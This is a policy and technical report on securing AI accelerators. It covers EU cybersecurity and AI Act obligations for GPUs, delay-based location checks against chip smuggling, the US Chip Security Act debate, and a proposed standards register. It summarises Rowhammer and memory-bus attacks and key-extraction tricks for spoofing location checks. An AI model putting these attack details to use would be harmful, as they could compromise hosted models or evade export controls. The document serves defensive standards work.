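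The GPU's class depends on its core function. A GPU is arguably a microprocessor because it runs programs, and secure boot and attestation are security-related functions, which points to class I. NVIDIA could reply that the GPU's core function is arithmetic and that the root of trust is only a component. The Act partly supports this argument, because containing a listed component does not by itself put a product in that component's class.

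Class I is still the better reading. The main function of any microprocessor is computing, so the category would be almost empty if that function had to be security. NVIDIA also sells confidential computing as a feature of the chip. The maker would have to compare its design with the Commission's technical descriptions of each class, adopted in November 2025.

Class II is less likely because it requires tamper resistance, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes probing inside the package. A separate chip that only holds keys could fall into class II or the critical class.

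The Act does not list complete servers. Under its rule on components, a DGX machine could therefore fall into the default class, even though its GPUs and network cards would be in class I if sold separately. Its maker could then assess it without a third party.

### Harmonised standards for chips

For a class I chip, the choice between self-assessment and a notified body depends largely on whether a harmonised standard exists. In early 2025 the Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for 41 standards to support the Act, with most of the product-specific ones due by 30 October 2026.

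CENELEC's TC 47X handles the semiconductor standards, including the draft prEN 18330. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after it is finished and the Official Journal cites it. If the standard for processors is cited late, makers of class I chips will need a notified body or a suitable certificate by December 2027, and assessors may not have the capacity for them all.

### How far the AI Act reaches hardware

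Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or support medical decisions, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality as threats, but does not mention hardware.

Article 15 of the AI Act places the cybersecurity duty on the provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market. Under the Act's introductory text, providers should take the underlying computing infrastructure into account where appropriate. A provider that runs a medical model on a shared A6000 with error correction off would have to consider Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory and can change the model's outputs. Article 15 places no such duty on NVIDIA, which makes the A6000.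 A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the Cyber Resilience Act could become the main way the AI Act affects chips.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applies its requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

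Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers hardware more directly. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belongs to this group. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce it a year later.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission published to help providers comply, goes into more detail. Its measures for unreleased weights include keeping encryption keys in a TPM and using confidential computing with attested trusted execution environments where appropriate. Signing is voluntary, and a company can use other methods. The code's hardware measures for leading AI developers still go further than TS 104 033, which requires neither a TPM nor attestation.

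### Finding a chip by signal delay

US export controls limit who may buy advanced AI chips, but a legal buyer can resell them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that import GPUs into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. It cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of NVIDIA chips to China in three months.

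*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the policy institute IAPS, proposed checking a chip's location by timing its replies. GPS is more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, often cannot get through data-centre walls.

In the delay-based method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its identity key, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so:

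distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance | Distance if the signal took a direct optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 100 ms | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |

The fibre figures are smaller because light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A cautious verifier would use the middle column, since a smuggler might have a faster radio link.

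Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore and answers a landmark there in 10 milliseconds. It must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China and Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, but it could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Ho Chi Minh City. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is under 150 kilometres away. The chip would have to answer in less than a millisecond to do that.

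A slow reply proves little about a chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can add delay but cannot remove it. A reply after 100 milliseconds could come from China or from a congested network in Singapore. The time the chip spends signing also adds to the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. Nearby landmarks are therefore important. In that paper's tests, the method located a B200 to within 79 kilometres, but a V100, whose landmarks were more distant, only to within 298 kilometres.

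*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier can narrow the area where a chip could be by combining several landmarks, because the chip must be within range of all of them at once.

The method also works only if the chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer the messages while the GPU ran in Shenzhen. The bus attacks of 2025 extracted such keys from CPUs, not GPUs, but smugglers would have the chips for years. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead of a key. This technique reached up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, which are weak evidence that it could tell millions of chips apart.

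### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Supporters later sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026.

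The text of the defence bill, which was not yet law, came out on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three export measures in the bill.

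Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed version to the House in June. The December wording may differ, but the June text shows how the duty could work. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could take several forms:

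- periodic audits at the buyer's site
- periodic declarations by a US-based or otherwise reliable company that controls the chips
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server
- another method that the department considers convincing.

The department would have to report to Congress after 210 days and propose rules after 270. The duty would cover chips for AI data centres, but not CPUs or chips in the United States. The department could consider stronger mechanisms two years after enactment.

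The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already linked chip exports to location. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes the rule's special authorisation for data-centre operators, which was available only to applicants who could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

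### For and against compulsory location checks

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that the United States does not know where its most important chips go. Inspectors alone cannot track them, because the agency that enforces export controls has few staff. With signal checks, inspectors would know where to look.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, broadly supports this case. It concludes that a central system of signal checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, is the most robust option and would cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

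Inspections also need careful design. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, points out that "periodic" visits could give a company time to move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrive. The department could easily address this by requiring visits at random or at very short notice.

Opponents question whether tracking would work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because the chips are deep inside servers and other infrastructure. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

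NVIDIA appears to take a different position in private. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a basic working prototype on H100 chips and adds that NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing location checks of this kind. Transformer gives an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Infeasibility is therefore a weak objection to basic checks, but it is much less certain that they would stop a determined smuggler.

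The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location functions could compromise the systems that chips power. Many AI servers have no direct internet connection, but their chips would need some network path to respond to outside servers. The chips' firmware would also need code to handle the messages, and an attacker could exploit a bug in that code. A central record of every chip's location would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services.

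The risk that a location check adds depends on its design. Confidential computing already requires the GPU to sign challenges, so the check could reuse tested code and send only a short signed reply. A chipmaker could reduce the risk further by publishing that code and blocking its access to the memory that holds the model's weights.

### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator met NVIDIA over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches and argued against adding them.

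A location check does not require a kill switch, since a chip can answer a timing message without being able to shut itself down. But for foreign customers, both raise the question of whether the US government can make an American company act against its buyers. Transformer reports that NVIDIA's main concern is losing these customers' trust, which could push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. When lawmakers moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

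CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and back doors. Huizenga's June wording is weaker. It provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or a location check that needs new hardware, but it does not clearly ban these features. An explicit ban would answer the objection better, especially as the department could later require stronger mechanisms.

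Even with an explicit ban, a buyer in China or elsewhere could not confirm what a chip does. Attestation shows only that the chip runs NVIDIA-approved firmware, which does not help a buyer who distrusts NVIDIA or the US government.

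## What to track when writing future standards

ETSI published TS 104 033 in May 2026. By August, GPUThor had shown that a Rowhammer attack could get past error correction, the main defense NVIDIA had recommended. This did not make the specification outdated, but only because the specification never mentions error correction. A committee that writes more exact requirements needs a way to notice when the facts behind them change. It could keep a public register with at least one row for each hardware property. Each row would give a measurable quantity, its latest value and source, the body responsible, and the change that should prompt a revision.

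### A register for AI hardware

The trigger values in this proposal are starting points for a committee to debate.

| Property | Quantity | Latest value and source | Body responsible | Revise when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and boot state | Share of accelerators that support attestation, and share whose users check the reports | Not published | Chip makers; cloud companies for use | Most new data-centre models support it |
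| Identity and boot state | Signature algorithms that accelerators accept for firmware | Public for open designs such as Caliptra; no count across products | Chip makers, NIST | An algorithm or key length still in service becomes breakable |
| Protection in use | Throughput lost in confidential mode | 1.0–7.5% (NVIDIA); under 1% to 39% (Asad and Grunseid) | Chip makers, PCI-SIG | Independent tests on agreed workloads stay below 5% |
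| Memory integrity | Time and access an attacker needs to take over a host with bit flips | Four days' preparation, then under two minutes, from an ordinary program (Lin and colleagues) | JEDEC, chip makers | See the full row below |
| Physical attack and leakage | Equipment cost of a memory-bus attack | Under €50 for DDR4 (Battering RAM); under $1,000 for DDR5 (TEE.fail) | Processor makers | A cheap attack works on a generation that the standard accepts for customers' premises |
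| Trustworthy manufacture | Smallest chip features at which imaging has found every planted change | 28 nanometres (Dorschel and colleagues) | Foundries, NIST | Imaging works at the feature size of current accelerators |
| All five | Age of the oldest known flaw still unfixed on a device in service | Not published | Operators, chip makers | The age passes a limit set by the committee |

### Why these quantities

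Memory engineers usually quote the Rowhammer threshold, the smallest number of row activations that flips a bit. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) puts it between 5,000 and 12,000 for recent DDR5 chips, no lower than the 4,800 that researchers had found by 2020. Attackers still learned to take over DDR5 machines in that period, but a committee that watched only this number would have concluded that memory had stopped getting worse.

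The number of bit flips per gigabyte is a flawed measure because it can jump while the hardware stays the same. On the RTX A6000, the published figure rose from 16 to 114,488 in about 13 months. Lin and colleagues had worked out that the memory applies its built-in defence only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not at every interval as earlier attackers had assumed. This let them activate the rows next to their target 6.6 times as intensively. The time and access needed for a complete attack are better measures because they describe what an attacker can do.

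OSG notes that GPUThor has no CVE number, the identifier that security teams use to track flaws. Counting entries in the public vulnerability catalogue would therefore miss it.

The equipment cost of a bus attack shows which attackers a standard has to consider. In 2020 the equipment was thought to cost $170,000, which few criminals would spend, but a single dishonest technician can afford today's devices.

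For attestation, the committee needs to know the share of accelerators that support it and the share of customers who check the reports. If few accelerators support it, the standard has to set requirements for chip makers. If most support it but few customers check the reports, the standard should set requirements for operators instead, because another duty on chip makers would achieve nothing.

The overhead of protecting data while it is being processed helps a standards committee decide when a recommendation ("should") can become a requirement ("shall"). Overhead measurements are hard to compare unless the tests use the same model, number of simultaneous requests, prompt length and software version.

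Firmware signatures belong in the register because a weak algorithm in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip.

The age of an unfixed flaw should be counted from the date it was published. The boot ROM flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra chip was published in 2018, so in 2026 it would count as eight years old in any console with that chip, even one bought recently. Memory can also outlast the server it came in. Taneja and Qureshi report that large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory modules from retired servers, so today's vulnerable DDR5 modules may stay in use for more than a decade.

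### Who could publish the missing values

University researchers publish most of the attack figures, but they can test only what they can buy or rent. GPUHammer explains that nobody had studied Rowhammer in GDDR6 or newer high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on GPUs because no open test equipment existed for them. Google has supported open test platforms for DDR5. Memory makers presumably test their own chips for Rowhammer, so they could publish a threshold for each HBM product.

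No public source reports what share of devices support attestation or what share use it. A committee could estimate support from product documents and sales figures. To measure use, it would need help from the companies that run verification services, which could count the distinct devices whose reports they check each month. That count would be a minimum because it would miss devices checked only by customers' own verifiers.

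Figures for how much confidential mode slows a chip are public but hard to compare. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf speed tests, could also run its existing workloads in confidential mode and report the results. Chip makers could list each product's firmware signature algorithm in one line of its data sheet, and cloud companies could publish the age of their oldest unfixed flaw without revealing which machines have it.

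Machines could also report attacks. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) applies remote attestation to Rowhammer. Memory controllers already raise an alarm when they detect an uncorrectable error or repeated correctable ones. If attestation reports included those alarms, operators could publish how often they occur across a fleet.

### The memory row in full

| Field | Entry |
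|---|---|
| Quantity | Shortest published time to take over the host by flipping bits, and the least access required |
| GDDR6 | Four days to prepare and under two minutes to finish, from an unprivileged program, with error correction and the IOMMU on; one RTX A6000 (Lin and colleagues, 2026) |
| DDR5 | 109 seconds at best, from a program on the machine, with default settings (Phoenix, 2025) |
| HBM2 | No attack on a GPU; bits flip after about 20,000 activations on laboratory equipment |
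| HBM3 and later, GDDR7 | No published attack |
| Bodies responsible | JEDEC for features of the memory chip; processor and GPU makers for using them; server makers and operators for settings |
| Review settings when | Someone defeats the recommended defences, or flips bits in a GPU with HBM |
| Review hardware requirements when | Systems with per-row counting go on sale, or someone bypasses it |
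| Last checked | December 2026 |

The DDR5 entry comes from *Phoenix*, which ETH Zürich and Google published in September 2025. DDR5's built-in defences have fewer gaps than DDR4's, and an attacker must stay synchronised with thousands of refresh operations to exploit those gaps. The Phoenix program detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 modules tested. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, all the modules came from SK hynix, and the team used only one AMD platform. The register should therefore record what researchers tested, so that readers don't assume the result applies to every manufacturer.

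The time in this row is the time for a complete attack, because flipping a bit in an undefended row is almost instant. DDR5 allows one activation of a bank about every 46 nanoseconds. At a threshold of 12,000 for each of the two rows beside the target, the attacker needs 24,000 activations:

24,000 × 46 nanoseconds ≈ 1.1 milliseconds

Attackers spend the rest of the time finding weak cells and avoiding the defences. A better defence should therefore increase the attack time recorded in the register, even if the threshold stays the same.

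Responsibility is harder to record. AMD tells customers to ask their memory or system manufacturer whether a machine is susceptible. Intel's *Rowhammer* warns that sharing the work among several companies makes protection harder to verify. It gives the example of per-row activation counting (PRAC) and directed refresh management, two DDR5 defences that the specification does not allow a system to use together. In directed refresh management, the processor specifies which row's neighbours the memory should refresh. The choice is simpler for a GPU because its memory is soldered to the board or sealed in the package, so the register can name the GPU maker as the first company to ask.

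Some entries in a register of defences will be disputed. Microsoft built a Rowhammer defence called Sigries into the memory controller of its Cobalt 200 processor. Small trackers detect busy rows in each section of a memory bank. If an attacker overloads a tracker, the controller switches to refreshing the neighbours of randomly chosen rows. Protection is weaker during these switches, and Microsoft accepted up to one hour of this per section per year. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that an attacker who rotates among many sections could cause a failure in about one second, compared with 13 years if the controller used random selection all the time. They had to infer Microsoft's settings, so the real figure may differ. The register should list both the defence and the challenge until Microsoft publishes the settings or someone tests a real machine.

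*When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) reports that PRAC's pauses leak information about other programs, much as refresh management's pauses do. The paper proposes pausing on a fixed schedule instead, which slows programs by 3.4% at a threshold of 1,024. A committee that required PRAC without addressing this leak would soon have to revise the standard.

### How long a protection takes to arrive

The table below traces one memory protection and one link protection from the published attack to the replacement of most machines. The link attack, Hermes, extracts a model from PCIe traffic.

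| Step | Memory: per-row counting | Link: encrypted direct access over PCIe |
|---|---|---|
| Attack published | 2014 | June 2020 |
| Specification revised | April 2024, about ten years later | 2020 for link encryption (IDE) and 2022 for device access (TDISP), up to two years later |
| First complete product | None confirmed by December 2026, over two and a half years later | Not yet shipping in June 2026 for the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested, about four years after TDISP |
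| Half the fleet replaced | 2032 (estimate) | 2030 (estimate) |

JEDEC announced Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) on 17 April 2024. According to *ARTA* (2026), earlier DDR5 specifications offered only counts for a whole bank or region. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* states that current DDR5 systems lack PRAC support, and no maker appears to have announced support since. One likely reason is that PRAC slows memory. *PVAC* (2026) lists a minimum of 48 nanoseconds between activations of a bank without PRAC and 52 with it, and Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking.

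Engineers were probably working on link encryption before the Hermes attack appeared, so the short gap between the attack and IDE doesn't measure how fast PCI-SIG reacts.

The estimates for the fleet use a simple formula:

share replaced = share of new machines with the protection × years since the first one shipped ÷ service life

Suppose complete products ship in early 2027, every new machine has the protection, and the fleet stays the same size. With a service life of ten years for memory and six for accelerators, half the memory would be protected after five years and half the accelerators after three. If only half of new machines have the protection, this would take ten years for memory (until 2037) and six for accelerators (until 2033).

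The growth of AI fleets makes the share of protected machines look better than it is. If a fleet doubles every year, more than half of its machines are always less than a year old. The older machines remain in the fleet, which is another reason to track the oldest unfixed flaw as well.

Changes that need no new silicon arrive much faster. NVIDIA published its advice on GPUHammer about six months after researchers reported the attack. For GPUThor it took 114 days, from 29 April 2026 to 21 August, when NVIDIA issued its notice according to The Next Web. Advice can also go out of date quickly. Turning on error correction had been NVIDIA's main recommendation for about 13 months when GPUThor became public. ISO's project tracks allow 18, 24 or 36 months for a standard, so even an 18-month project begun after NVIDIA issued the advice could have finished after the advice had failed.

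A committee should keep requirements on settings separate from requirements on silicon. The settings requirements could go in a short Technical Specification, which an ETSI committee can approve without a vote of national bodies. It would cover error correction, the IOMMU, minimum firmware versions, revoked keys and tenant separation. Some requirements for link protection can go there too, because NVIDIA's staging buffer has protected PCIe traffic without TDISP since July 2023.

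Changing memory settings gives only limited protection. AMD recommends refreshing memory more often than normal. Taneja and Qureshi put the maximum number of activations of a DDR5 bank in one refresh period at 620,000, so doubling the refresh rate still leaves an attacker about 310,000, far more than the 24,000 needed. More frequent refreshes may help the chip's own defence but don't replace it.

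Requirements on silicon need a start date several years ahead, so that designers can include them in unfinished chips. A future standard could usefully require the counter test mode for PRAC, which Intel notes is optional in DDR5, so that a laboratory could check that the counters work.

### How to follow drafts

ISO gives every project a four-digit stage code. The first two digits show the stage, and the last two show the project's progress within it. A code ending in 20 means the main work or vote has begun, 60 means it has ended, and 99 means the project can move on.

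| Code | What is happening |
|---|---|
| 10.20 | National bodies are voting on a proposed project |
| 10.60 | The vote has closed |
| 10.99 | The committee has approved the project |
| 20.20 | Experts are writing a working draft |
| 30.20 | National bodies are commenting on a committee draft |
| 40.20 | National bodies are voting on a draft standard |
| 50.20 | The final vote is open |
| 60.60 | ISO has published the standard |

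Anyone who wants to add a hardware requirement should act by stage 30. At stage 50, national bodies can do little more than approve or reject the text.

ISO, IEC and ITU exchange monthly lists of new work. The lists cover every subject, and the August one includes proposals on both edge computing security and stingless bee honey (ISO, 2026). Searching by committee makes relevant proposals easier to find. SC 27 covers security, SC 42 covers AI and IEC TC 47 covers semiconductors. In the April list (ISO, 2026), the proposals from TC 47 and its subcommittees concern wafer defects, heat models, sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but not security.

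A project disappears from these lists once its committee approves it, and after that the working group's own records are more useful. The *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, which writes security evaluation standards, gives target dates for several drafts.

ETSI's AI security committee links to its work programme from its public page. Readers can learn of work earlier from letters between committees. ITU lists a March 2026 letter from ETSI's committee on AI security work, and a letter in which ITU's security group announced a report on evaluating AI agents.

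Outsiders usually have to rely on announcements to follow consortium drafts. When JEDEC released PRAC, the chair of its memory committee said work was under way to add it to other memory families (TechPowerUp, 2024). LPDDR6 followed in July 2025. Conferences can also give early warning. At one NIST workshop, Micron spoke about memory security and the test company Keysight spoke about attacks on AI inference chips.

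### Drafts open in late 2026

The stages below are the latest the standards bodies have published. Some date from as early as March, so several projects may now be at a different stage.

| Draft | Subject | Stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18330 | Security of chips and secure elements | European draft | The EU asked for most product standards by 30 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 27115-1 | Describing the security architecture of complex systems | Committee draft | June 2027 |
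| ISO/IEC 20897-1, revision | Requirements for physically unclonable functions | Working draft | March 2028 |
| ISO/IEC TS 27115-2 | Evaluating that architecture | Planned | October 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 20897-2, revision | Tests for physically unclonable functions | First working draft due January 2027 | March 2029 |
| ISO/IEC 26160 | Common Criteria evaluation of AI functions | Working draft | Not given |
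| ISO/IEC 25959 | Scoring attacks on deep learning | Working draft | Not given |
| ISO/IEC 25545 | Security and privacy in edge computing | 10.60 in August | Not given |
| ISO/IEC TS 27116-1 | Using one evaluation for several purposes | 10.20 in April | Not given |
| ITU-T X.sra-eAI | Assessing security risks of AI on edge devices | Proposed in June | Not given |
| PCIe 8.0 | Next generation of PCIe | In development | 2028 |

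Expected dates for standards often slip. WG 3 had planned to finish ISO/IEC TS 27115-1 in September 2026 but asked for nine more months. ISO and IEC published the revised parts of Common Criteria in May, according to iTeh Standards' *May 2026* (2026), so those parts are no longer on lists of upcoming standards.

A physically unclonable function is a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences, so the factory does not have to store a secret in fuses. The revised standards could give buyers a way to test accelerators that use these circuits for identification.

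The two AI projects in WG 3 may do less for hardware than their titles suggest. ISO/IEC 25959 concentrates on image recognition, such as face recognition and driving. Preliminary study 25543, described in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), could matter more. It covers how to evaluate products that do not fit the usual model of a product on the customer's premises, including cloud systems, licensed processor designs and AI. Its result could determine whether a laboratory can certify a rented GPU together with the drivers and host it depends on. No draft in the table clearly includes a Rowhammer test for accelerators.

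### Hardware changes that would alter the requirements

Rack-scale systems change what a verifier has to check. Suppose that one processor in 1,000 has outdated firmware, independently of the others. The chance that all 108 GPUs and CPUs in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack are current is:

0.999^108 ≈ 90%

A key service that required a perfect report would refuse one rack in ten. Once such racks are common, a standard should specify whether an operator may exclude a faulty processor and continue, and how the remaining processors provide evidence that they have cut it off. ISO/IEC TS 27115 could provide a method for evaluating a rack as a whole.

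An accelerator built from several suppliers' chiplets would have untrusted connections inside its package. TS 104 033 recommends protection between the CPU and the accelerator, but not between two parts of the same accelerator. The standard should be revised when the first commercial accelerator combines processor chiplets from competing companies. The new text would need to require a report from each chiplet and protection for the weights on the links between chiplets.

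Processing in memory, in which the memory chip does some of the arithmetic itself to save the time and energy of moving data to a processor, would break assumptions behind two kinds of protection. Confidential computing on CPUs relies on encrypting data before it reaches memory, but a memory chip cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted weights. It would need the key, and therefore its own root of trust and attestation. The chip might also activate rows for its own calculations without a command for each one. A defence such as Sigries, which counts activations in the processor's memory controller, would then miss some of them, so the counting would have to happen inside the memory.

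ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) lists neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, among the new technologies the joint committee is addressing. Some neuromorphic chips store a model's weights as electrical resistance in the same circuits that do the arithmetic, and the weights remain when the power goes off. To follow a rule that memory must be wiped between tenants, operators would have to physically reprogram those circuits, and a stolen chip could still hold the model.
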